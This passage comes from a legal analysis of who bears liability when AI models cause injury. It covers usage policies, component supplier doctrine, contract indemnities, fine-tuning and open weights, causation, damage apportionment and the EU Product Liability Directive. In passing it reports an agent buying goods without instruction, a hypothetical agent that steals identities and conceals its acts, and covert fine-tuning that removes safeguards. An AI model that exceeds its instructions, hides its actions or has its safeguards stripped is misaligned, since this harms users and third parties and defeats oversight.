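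OpenAI bars customers from offering tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Its ban on automating high-stakes actions without human review also covers the safety components of products, which would include a car's braking system. Neither rule defines how much involvement or review is enough. Under an earlier version of the policy, the maker of an app that played a longevity doctor asked on OpenAI's developer forum, in a post titled *API usage policy*, whether a professional had to review the chat messages. If a customer willing to comply cannot tell what a rule requires, a court may doubt that the rule is an adequate warning.

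OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a blunter disclaimer that OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness. Read alone, it might persuade a court that customers bear the risk of medical use, but the same document has rules for ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose users must exercise independent judgment about patients "without relying primarily or solely on the output". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* notes that OpenAI also presented GPT-5 as a source of help with health questions. After *Stevens*, a plaintiff would argue that this marketing cancelled out the disclaimer. The narrower instruction to verify each answer would probably carry more weight in court, because it is more useful to a clinician and fits the way OpenAI sells the product.

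Some lawyers see these documents mainly as protection for the developer. Baker Donelson, a US law firm, read OpenAI's 2025 revision as an attempt to limit liability by notifying users that the model's output does not replace professional advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes Brenda Leong, a lawyer who heads an AI practice, as saying that people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is not their doctor or lawyer. That is reasonable to ask of an adult who types a question into a chatbot, but it doesn't apply to a patient who doesn't know that software suggested the dose.

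Under the Restatement commentary that the court quoted in *Webb*, a component supplier does not have to warn a sophisticated buyer about dangers that arise because the component is unsuited to the buyer's special purpose. This would excuse a model developer for not warning about problems with one hospital's private abbreviations, but it would not excuse a failure to warn about decimal errors that appear in several products.

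The classification also affects who has to prove what. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025), a standard jury instruction, requires the injured person to prove that an exception to the component parts doctrine applies. If the injured person shows that the model lacked a required warning, the developer must then prove that it reasonably relied on the integrator.

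### When reliance becomes unreasonable

Courts consider how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could have warned people directly. The riskier the product, the more the supplier may have to do, such as asking how the buyer warns its own customers. Under *Webb*, a supplier may presume that others will do their legal duty, but may not ignore known facts suggesting a substantial risk that they won't.

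The most damaging evidence against a developer would be a report that a particular integrator ignores the usage policy. If a hospital complains that a dosing tool has no review step and the developer keeps supplying the tool's maker, the developer would struggle to argue that it relied on that company to follow the policy. An advertisement promising "no pharmacist needed" would be nearly as damaging if the developer saw it or should have seen it. Courts judge the buyer's reliability by what a reasonable supplier would have known, so deliberate ignorance is a poor defence.

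The integrator's motives also matter. The commentary to section 388 recognises that a manufacturer may keep quiet about a dangerous ingredient if a warning would hurt sales. A warning message that interrupts a busy nurse can hurt sales in the same way. A general suspicion that integrators will leave out warnings for this reason probably wouldn't make it unreasonable to rely on them, or no supplier could ever use the defence, but it is a good reason to question integrators in medicine or transport.

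Developers can ask customers how they use a model, and Anthropic's commercial terms oblige customers to answer reasonable requests for this information. OpenAI once went further. Its record of policy changes shows that customers had to register their applications until November 2022, when OpenAI replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. Monitoring is a weaker check on whether anyone reviews the model's answers. A plaintiff could cite the old system as proof that checking customers in advance was feasible. OpenAI would reply that it has far more customers now, and that the cases on component suppliers excuse it from inspecting every product.

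A developer can also warn end users directly more easily than an asbestos broker can, because the broker's material is mixed into cement. The developer's model writes the words or numbers that the integrator's software receives, and the developer can train it to add a caution to any dose. The integrator could remove the caution, but the developer would then have tried to warn both the integrator and the end user, and it would be much harder to call its conduct careless. Users would soon ignore cautions on every answer, so this works best for a few grave risks.

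Sometimes no warning is needed because the user already knows the danger. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the Supreme Court of California held that an air conditioning manufacturer need not warn a highly trained technician about a danger well known in his trade. An integrator or developer might make the same argument about nurses, who know that a tenfold overdose can kill but may not know that the program they are using sometimes misplaces a decimal point.

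### Why a warning does not excuse a bad design

Warning claims and design claims are separate, so a supplier can defeat one and still be liable on the other. The jury in *Webb* found no design defect but held Special Electric liable for failure to warn. A supplier that warned adequately can also be liable for a defective design. According to the commentary to the 1998 Restatement, a warning is not a substitute for a reasonably safe design. If a company can reasonably remove a risk by changing the product, it generally has to do so, even if a label would have told people how to avoid it.

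In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Supreme Court of Texas upheld a verdict against a tyre manufacturer despite a prominent warning on the tyre. A mechanic had mounted a 16-inch tyre on a slightly larger rim, and it exploded. The label warned against exactly that, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. The court upheld the verdict because a safer design for the tyre's edge was available and competitors already used it. A safer design also protects people who miss or disregard even an excellent warning.

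A developer that could cheaply have released a version with fewer decimal errors therefore can't rely on a line in its documentation telling integrators to check the figures. The same goes for an integrator that could have compared every dose with a table of safe limits. Anthropic's rule on independent dose limits for equipment suggests that such a safeguard is feasible. The integrator is better placed to add it because the developer doesn't know which drugs the hospital stocks.

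Warnings matter more when no practicable change would remove an error. This is often true of general-purpose models, because developers can reduce invented facts but have not eliminated them. In those cases, a jury may mainly have to judge whether the developer's list of known limitations was specific and candid.

### What the contract can and cannot do

A usage policy is also part of a contract, and contracts do several jobs that are easily confused.

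An integrator that uses a model in a way the developer's contract forbids may lose its access, and the breach may help the developer argue that the integrator caused the harm. But the breach does not by itself defeat an injured person's claim against the developer.

A contract can limit what the integrator may recover from the developer. The terms of both companies in the table cap most claims at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability. Such a clause applies only between the developer and the integrator.

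A contract can also include an indemnity, a promise by one company to repay the other if a third party sues it. In these contracts, the developers promise to cover intellectual property claims, such as those over copyright, while the integrator promises to cover many of the claims that an injured person might bring.

| | Anthropic, current terms | OpenAI, May 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Developer repays the integrator for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
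| Integrator repays the developer for | Claims related to its data, or to use that breaks the usage policy | Claims related to its application or content, or to use that breaks the agreement |
| Cap on most other liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Does the cap apply to indemnities? | No | No |

OpenAI's version is broader, because a claim over an injury caused by the integrator's product would almost always be related to its application. A revised agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026), so newer customers may have different terms.

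Suppose an integrator on terms like these paid the developer $50,000 in the past year, and its product injures someone whose loss is $1 million. If the integrator pays the victim and then sues the developer for a share, the cap limits its recovery to $50,000. If the victim collects from the developer instead, the developer can demand the full $1 million from the integrator, because the terms don't cap indemnities.

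The integrator's indemnity might not cover the developer's full loss. Anthropic's terms excuse the integrator to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law or breach of the agreement, and the two companies would argue about whether selling a defective model counts as either. Courts in many states also refuse to read an indemnity as covering a company's own negligence unless the wording is clear. Even if the indemnity applies, the developer may recover little if the integrator is a start-up that goes bankrupt.

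These clauses do not normally bind a patient or pedestrian who never agreed to them. That person can sue the developer for the full loss the law allows, and the contract only determines who bears that loss afterwards. Pending bills would change some of this, but at present an indemnity moves money between companies without reducing anyone's duty to the public. It may weaken the developer's incentive to warn if the developer expects the integrator to pay.

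### The dosing assistant

The developer's review term probably would not count as an adequate warning about decimal errors. The developer told the integrator that medical answers need checking, but not that the model had misplaced decimal points elsewhere, so the integrator, like Johns-Manville, knew about the danger only in general. The developer has a better argument on reliance, because it had no report that this integrator ignored its terms. But it must prove both parts of the *Webb* defence, and it could easily have e-mailed its medical customers about the errors. It could still argue that an integrator willing to remove the review message would have ignored the e-mail too. If the patient recovers damages from the developer, the breach of the review term may entitle the developer to repayment from the integrator, but this does not reduce the patient's damages.

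## Changes made downstream, proof of cause and division of damages

Contracts determine which company repays the other, but only after a court has found that someone owes the injured person damages. The integrator may have changed the model so much that the developer argues the integrator caused the harm. The injured person must overcome that argument, prove what caused the injury, and then collect from companies that may not all be able to pay.

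### What an integrator can change

The lightest change is a new system prompt. It can alter much of what the user sees without changing the model. A model told to answer in one line, for example, may drop a warning it would otherwise have added.

An integrator can also have its software look up documents, such as a hospital's list of approved drugs, and add passages from them to each request. If the list is out of date, a sound model may repeat the list's errors.

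Tools let a model act as well as answer, for example by searching the web or placing an order, so an error can do harm before anyone reads the output. Ramakrishnan cites OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought $31 worth of eggs on its user's credit card without instruction.

Fine-tuning alters a model more deeply because it changes the weights. Williams and colleagues report that it typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. They also describe an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own interface to covertly fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. An integrator can therefore undo a developer's safety work without having a copy of the weights.

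Anyone who downloads published weights can make all these changes, and can strip out the safeguards, without the developer knowing.

### When a change shifts responsibility

Section 402A makes a seller strictly liable only if the product is expected to reach the user without substantial change, and does. Under the official commentary, a seller of coffee beans contaminated with arsenic probably stays liable after the buyer roasts them. A maker of pig iron is less likely to be liable when a distant buyer makes a child's tricycle from the iron and the iron proves unsuitable. The commentary's test is whether responsibility for finding and preventing the danger has passed to the company that made the change. It gives no rule for when that happens, because there were no decisions on the point in 1965.

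For a model, this means the size of a change matters less than its connection to the injury. An integrator might rewrite the system prompt, add a drug list and redesign every screen without affecting the model's tendency to misplace decimal points, and the developer would remain responsible for that tendency. A smaller change can matter more if it creates the danger, as when an integrator trains the model to stop requesting clarification about which unit the user means.

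The developer's expectations matter too, since the 1998 Restatement counts foreseeable modification among the risks a maker must consider. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service would struggle to argue that fine-tuning was unforeseeable, though it may not have foreseen that a customer would use mislabelled data. Its case for shifting responsibility is strongest when the change created the danger and it had no reason to anticipate that change. States differ on changes that were foreseeable but deliberate. New York's ruling on the cut safety gate in *Robinson* protects the maker from a design claim even when the change was foreseeable.

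Developers can easily foresee that people will remove safeguards from published weights. Removal takes only modest skill, and Ramakrishnan writes that researchers have not yet succeeded in building safeguards that resist it. Williams and colleagues note that some developers disclaim liability for modified versions, which suggests that they expect people to make them. A company that publishes a model with safeguards should therefore assume that copies without them will circulate.

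A developer that publishes its model's weights could still cite *Robinson* and say that it supplied a safe product. But the manufacturer in that case had to hand over its moulding machine to sell it, whereas a developer can sell access to a model and keep the weights. The injured person would therefore do better to argue that publishing the weights was careless. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of terrorists who build a biological weapon with a modified version of a model that Meta has published. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. He would not expect Meta to be liable if Chinese laboratories learned from the model, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system hurt someone.

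Such a claim could fail if publishing a model that is good at finding security flaws helps defenders more than attackers, which Ramakrishnan argues negligence law can take into account. It could also fail if equally capable models were already available for download, because the attacker might have used one of those instead.

### Whether to regulate the companies that modify models

Legislators could deal with these changes before anyone is hurt by regulating modifiers directly. The strongest reason to do so is that modifiers can undo the precautions the law requires of developers. If only the developer has duties, a regulator may be unable to act against the firm whose modification created the risk. Someone who has downloaded the weights may also be better placed than the developer to find and fix the problems that a modification causes.

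The case against rests mainly on how many modifiers there are. Williams and colleagues report that one website hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others, and that Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. The modifiers range from hobbyists to multinational companies. Most could not afford the testing a large developer can, and a firm that reaches the model only through an interface may be unable to do that testing even if it could pay for it.

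Placing every duty on the original developer would be simpler to enforce, but developers might then forbid useful modifications. Williams and colleagues, writing mainly about the European Union and the United Kingdom, recommend voluntary guidance for both developers and modifiers, and binding rules that make developers reduce the risk from later changes. They would hold duties in reserve for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This approach seems sensible for catastrophic risks, where the danger comes from the model's abilities. It offers less to a patient hurt by a badly adapted dosing tool, who would depend on a lawsuit because any one tool may put too few people at risk to attract a regulator's attention.

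### Proving that the model caused the harm

HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a law firm's outlook, finds little case law on causation or on dividing liability when AI injures a patient. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples of harm from modified models, and suggest that the link between a modification and an injury may be hard to prove. Such harm may therefore be more common than the verified examples indicate.

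The plaintiff must first show that the injury came from the model rather than from the integrator's software, an outdated document or the person who read the output. In the suicide cases, companies also point to the victim's history. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI alleges in its answer to the complaint in *Raine* that Adam Raine was already mentally ill.

To test whether fine-tuning caused an error, an expert could send the same requests to the original model and the adapted copy thousands of times and compare their error rates. If the original misplaces a decimal point in 2 of every 10,000 doses and the copy does so in 10, about eight in ten of the copy's errors are due to the fine-tuning, so it probably caused the error in dispute. If the original makes the mistake in 8 of every 10,000 doses instead, most of the copy's errors would have happened without the fine-tuning. Some courts accept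 similar reasoning about drugs and chemicals when exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease. The test requires both versions to be available, and a developer may retire a model long before trial. A careful lawyer would ask the court early on to order the developer to preserve it.

If the tests don't settle the matter, *Summers v. Tice* (1948) might help. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The Supreme Court of California held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. The opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Allocation of Liability*, quotes an earlier case in which the court refused to "exonerate both from liability, although each was negligent". The rule helps only a plaintiff who can prove that every possible culprit was careless. If the integrator was careless and the developer was not, uncertainty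 about the source of the error does not make the developer liable.

### Proving that carelessness caused it

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must also show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the injury. If a developer tested its model too little and the model gave someone dangerous advice, the plaintiff must show that better testing would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back.

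Gabriel Weil argues that AI's opacity makes proving that a developer's negligence caused an injury too hard, because nobody can trace a harmful answer back through the model's weights to a test the company skipped. In his 2024 essay *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he writes that identifying a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury is likely to be "extremely difficult", and that courts do not treat declining to build or release the system as such a step. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities through fake e-mails and hides what it has done. The user is innocent, and the victims may be unable to name any precaution that would have stopped the agent. Weil would therefore make developers strictly liable.

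Weil supports his point about release with a comparison to driving. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects them to be just as narrow about AI, asking only whether a company followed established safety practices.

Ramakrishnan replies that negligence already covers a decision to release something too dangerous. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He has found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. If a jury found the release careless, causation would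 be simple to prove, since the model could not have hurt anyone without being released. But *Lance* concerned a drug that no patient should take, and few general-purpose models will be that harmful.

His stronger reply is that courts relax the rules of proof when strict rules would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In warning cases, many courts let a jury presume that people would have heeded an adequate warning. Some courts have gone further when the defendant's fault was clear:

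- In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a hospital mistakenly prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. There was no direct evidence that the excess, rather than the drug itself, was to blame. Judge Calabresi, who later reasoned the same way in *Liriano*, held that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may find that the act caused it.
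- In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not go back for a sailor who had gone overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the defendant had to pay full damages.
- In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), two people drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. California's highest court made the motel prove that its failings were not the cause.

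Judges can be flexible because a jury usually decides fault and causation in a single verdict. Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability might hurt some plaintiffs, because judges who hear no evidence of fault would have less reason to be lenient about causation and might dismiss more cases. He admits that this is speculative.

The precedents answer much of Weil's argument when a company is plainly careless, for example by ignoring repeated reports of the same error. They help much less in his example of the dishonest agent, because the victims there cannot point to any careless act. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction would help those victims, but courts have not yet adopted it for AI.

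### Logs and open weights

A developer that serves its model through an interface can log each request and answer. With those records, the injured person can show which model answered, what it received and what it returned. The developer may also use the logs to clear itself, for example by showing that the model gave the right dose and the integrator's software displayed it wrongly. The logs are not always available, because developers delete records after a time and some business customers arrange for them to keep none.

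Users of a downloaded model leave no such record with the developer. In Ramakrishnan's example, a criminal uses an open-weight model in a cyberattack, and the victims struggle to prove that the attacker used that model. Because causation is harder to prove in such cases, a company worried about lawsuits may find it legally safer to publish a model than to host it, even though publishing is riskier for the public.

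Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law offsets this better than strict liability does. Under negligence, a developer that chooses the riskier form of release without a good reason is more likely to be found at fault. Under strict liability, the choice would affect its legal position only by making the evidence harder to find. Negligence law offsets the problem only partly, because a victim who can't identify the model never gets to argue about the developer's reasons for publishing it.

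### The dosing assistant

The developer offered the fine-tuning service, so it could hardly call the training on hospital notes unexpected. Responsibility would shift to the integrator if that training introduced the decimal errors, but not if the original model already made them. The earlier reports suggest that the original model did, and comparing the two versions could confirm this. Because the assistant used the developer's interface, there may also be a log of the harmful suggestion as the model first produced it. The patient would still have to link the error to something the developer carelessly failed to do, such as warning its medical customers. The presumption that people heed warnings would help the patient, but the developer could try to rebut it by pointing to the integrator's decision to remove the review message.

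### Dividing the $2 million

Suppose the jury finds all three organisations liable and assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the integrator, 25 per cent to the hospital and 15 per cent to the developer. Weil explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that a plaintiff may be able to sue every company in the chain but can never collect more than the full loss. The amount each defendant pays depends on the state.

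Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the developer owes $300,000, the hospital $500,000 and the integrator $1.2 million. The American Medical Association (2025) lists Arkansas as a state with this rule. Florida generally follows it too, which is why Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages in *Benavides*.

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $2 million from any of the three. Friedman, a New York appeals judge, described the traditional rule as applying "no matter how small that tortfeasor's proportionate share of the fault" (a tortfeasor is someone who commits a civil wrong). A developer that paid everything could then seek contribution, meaning repayment of the others' shares. It would recover $1.2 million from the integrator and $500,000 from the hospital, leaving it with the same $300,000.

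Most states govern contribution by statute, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart updated in June 2026. Massachusetts and North Carolina split the loss equally among those liable instead of following the jury's percentages. Under that rule, the developer's share would be about $667,000.

The rules matter most when a defendant can't pay. If the integrator is insolvent and uninsured, its $1.2 million share goes unpaid. Some states redistribute an unpaid share among the remaining defendants in proportion to their fault. The hospital's and developer's shares are in the ratio of 25 to 15, so in those states the developer owes three-eighths of the unpaid share, or $450,000. With its own $300,000, it owes $750,000 in total.

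| Rule | Most the developer can finally lose if the integrator is insolvent | What the patient can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| Joint and several, with the missing share redistributed | $750,000 | $2 million |
| Joint and several, with no redistribution | $1.5 million | $2 million |

In the last row, the patient collects everything from the developer, which recovers only the hospital's $500,000. If the patient had pursued the hospital instead, the developer would have lost $300,000 and the hospital would have lost the rest.

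Most states now use a compromise between these rules, and Kennedys' *The Consequences of Being Even 1% Liable* counts fifteen jurisdictions that keep pure joint and several liability. The American Law Institute's *Torts* (2000), its Restatement volume on apportionment, sets out several alternatives and does not choose one for the whole country. Some states set a threshold. In Texas, a defendant pays only its own percentage unless its share of the responsibility reaches about half, according to *Joint and Several Liability* by the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit such suits. The developer would owe $300,000 in Texas. The state also lets a defendant ask the jury to assign fault to a company that isn't in the lawsuit, so the developer could blame an integrator that the patient had not sued.

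In a California negligence case, each defendant can have to pay all of the economic loss, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. If $1.2 million of the patient's loss were economic, the developer could have to pay that plus 15 per cent of the remaining $800,000, a total of $1.32 million.

White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability* (2020) reports that Connecticut redistributes uncollectable shares in negligence cases but keeps full joint and several liability for defective products. The developer would therefore bear $750,000 if it were only negligent, but might have to pay all $2 million if the model were a defective product. Massachusetts, North Carolina and Virginia do not recognise strict product liability in tort, but they keep joint and several liability. In those states, the patient could sue for negligence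 or for breach of an implied warranty, a promise of fitness that the law reads into a sale. In Massachusetts, a warranty claim works much like strict liability and needs no proof of carelessness. On either claim, the patient could collect the whole sum from any defendant found liable.

Kennedys gives the usual justification for joint liability, which is that it is less unfair to burden a defendant that was slightly at fault and can pay than to leave an innocent victim without compensation. The developer would object that this makes it an unpaid insurer for every start-up that builds on its model. That objection would be fair if the developer had no say in who its customers were, but it does choose them, and it could require those selling medical products to carry insurance. It would then be much less likely to have to pay the missing $1.2 million.

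For the most serious harms, the developer may be unable to pay. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover no more than around $10 billion. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. Each carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might decide that the company had been careful because it chose the safer release, which would save it from bankruptcy.

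## European rules on components, software and foreseeable misuse

EU legislation has settled several questions that US judges are still deciding case by case. The two most important laws are the revised Product Liability Directive, which determines who must compensate an injured person, and the AI Act, which sets safety duties for companies. Regulators enforce the AI Act with fines, but it gives victims no claim for compensation.

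The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which had left products launched that day under neither set of rules. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, so a model released in 2025 does too, unless its developer later changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product.

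Liability under the directive is strict. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of private data. Someone who loses savings by following a bank chatbot's advice must rely on other law because the loss is purely financial. Victims of discrimination or a breach of privacy must also rely on other law.

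### Software, components and connected services

The directive's definition of a product includes software. According to the recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims and help courts interpret it), this applies whether the software sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription service. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The argument in *Garcia* over whether an app is a product or a service would therefore hardly arise in Europe.

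A developer could still argue that its model only supplied information. The recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product, much as US courts excluded the ideas in the mushroom guide. But the recitals count software as a product because it can cause damage "through its execution". A dose that a program calculates for one patient fits that description well. A long conversation that reinforces a user's delusions is harder to classify.

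It is also unclear whether a model on its own counts as software, because the recitals mention AI systems but not models. Under the AI Act, a model is the mathematical core, and it becomes a system that people can use once somebody adds an interface. In a December 2025 law journal article, *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg read the directive as covering both. This seems right, because a component can be any item, "tangible or intangible", that somebody integrates into a product or connects to it.

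Components also include related services, meaning digital services without which a product could not perform one of its functions. The recitals give as examples live traffic data in a navigation system and a voice assistant that controls other devices. Internet access does not count as a related service. A model that a product reaches through a programming interface closely fits the definition, because the product loses a function if the developer switches the model off.

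### Foreseeable use in the test of defect

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after release. Unlike the 1998 US Restatement, the directive does not require the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design. But a court cannot find a product defective only because a better version exists, so the existence of a newer model with fewer errors would not be enough to prove a defect.

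Legislators weakened the wording on misuse. The European Commission's original proposal, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), listed "the reasonably foreseeable use and misuse of the product" among the circumstances. The final article mentions only use, and misuse appears in a recital, where foreseeable use includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. A recital can't override an article, but this one explains what "use" covers, and a court would probably follow it. Its examples resemble the drivers and factory workers in the American cases.

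The recitals describe foreseeable use as the result of lawful and readily predictable behaviour, so a developer has a good argument that an attack planned with its model isn't foreseeable use. But if the product is defective for another reason, a third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals give the example of an intruder who exploits a security flaw.

Under one more recital, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer does not escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Under another, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. This largely answers the developer's objection that nobody could have predicted a particular reply, an objection Abungu wanted US judges to reject in negligence cases.

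### The component maker's liability and its defence

An injured person can sue the maker of the finished product, which is liable for defects in the components it built in. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. Each company can be liable for the full loss. If either is based outside the Union, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the company's authorised representative in the Union, which matters because many model developers are American.

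The component maker has a defence if it proves that the finished product's defect is attributable to that product's design or to instructions that the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. This defence resembles the US component parts doctrine, but under California's version the injured person bears the burden of proof.

The directive has no counterpart to substantial participation. A developer does not become liable as a component maker by helping to design a product around a sound model. But it might count as a manufacturer of the finished product, since the definition of manufacturer covers anyone who "develops" a product.

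The wording does not settle whether a developer is liable when its model gives wrong figures and the integrator's product omits a check that would have caught them. The developer would attribute the defect to the missing check, and the injured person would answer that the model was defective whatever the integrator did. The second argument looks stronger, because otherwise a developer could escape liability for almost any error by arguing that the integrator should have caught it. No court has ruled on the point.

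### Control after release

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control.

Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a developer that runs its model on its own computers keeps control for as long as it offers the model. If its update makes an integrator's product unsafe, the developer cannot argue in its defence that the original version was sound. The US component cases did not address this question. The directive does not oblige anybody to issue updates, but a manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary update when it could have done so may be liable for the resulting harm.

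Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was within the manufacturer's control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew. A developer could use this defence for a type of failure that researchers had never seen, but hardly for invented facts or misplaced decimals, which are well known. Member states may abolish the defence, at least for some products.

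### Evidence and presumptions

In many European countries, parties to a lawsuit can demand far fewer documents from each other than in the United States. Under the directive, a person who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. The order must be proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. A defendant may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form that an outsider can understand.

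The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

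Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

The presumption most useful against AI companies applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove a defect or causal link, even after disclosure. The person then has to show only that the defect or causal link is likely. The recitals name machine learning as one source of complexity, and the person does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes proof difficult.

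The defendant can rebut every one of these presumptions, but they still go further than current US law. They also go further than Ramakrishnan's proposal on clear malfunctions, under which liability would still depend on carelessness. The rule on complexity still requires some evidence that the product was probably at fault. A patient who can show that a dose was wrong, but not that the software probably caused the error, would lose.

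### Substantial modification

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Product safety rules decide which changes are substantial. If those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and also creates or increases a hazard. The new manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part it did not modify. This will be hard with a fine-tuned model because fine-tuning may change any of its weights.

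A model developer's liability depends largely on what counts as "outside the manufacturer's control". Modifications that a manufacturer "authorises or consents to" are within its control. A developer that sells fine-tuning through its own interface arguably consents to the changes its customers make there, so it could remain liable for defects that their training introduces. The developer would cite a recital under which merely making integration technically possible is not consent. But that recital is about connecting products to each other, and a paid training service involves the developer much more closely. Publishers of open-weight models have a stronger argument that modifications are outside their control, since others make them on their own machines.

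### Free software and contract terms

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts code in a public repository is therefore not liable under it, even if a company builds that code into a product it sells. In that case, the company is liable for defects in the code.

Companies that publish model weights cannot assume that they qualify for the directive's exemption for free and open-source software. The software's licence must let anyone run, study, change and share it, and some open-weight licences restrict what people may do. The exemption also excludes commercial supply, which includes supplying software for a price, or for personal data that the company uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. The directive does not specify whether publishing weights to attract customers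 to a paid service is commercial. A court could easily decide that it is, since the directive treats giveaways in a sponsoring campaign as commercial.

No contract can limit or exclude liability to the injured person, and national law may not cap it. Companies can still agree among themselves who ultimately bears the loss. The directive expressly lets a small software maker obtain the integrator's promise not to seek repayment from it. Large model developers do not need this protection because their contract terms already favour them.

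### Which countries have acted

A directive takes effect through national laws, and all 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt theirs. Many will miss the deadline. The law firm Reed Smith's summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve states had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

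Germany's parliament then passed its law in October, and it applies from 9 December to apps, cloud services and AI (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). Austria is further behind. Five days before the deadline, its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

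The delay matters because a directive does not normally create obligations between private parties by itself. A patient in a country that has not yet implemented the directive would generally have to rely on existing national law, which judges should interpret as consistently with the directive as the national wording allows.

National laws will also differ somewhat, although the directive allows stricter or looser rules only in specified cases. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not let manufacturers use the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps that defence except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have drafted easier conditions for the presumption based on complexity, and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

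### Separate duties under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates companies according to their role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. Most duties fall on the providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants and AI in certain medical devices.

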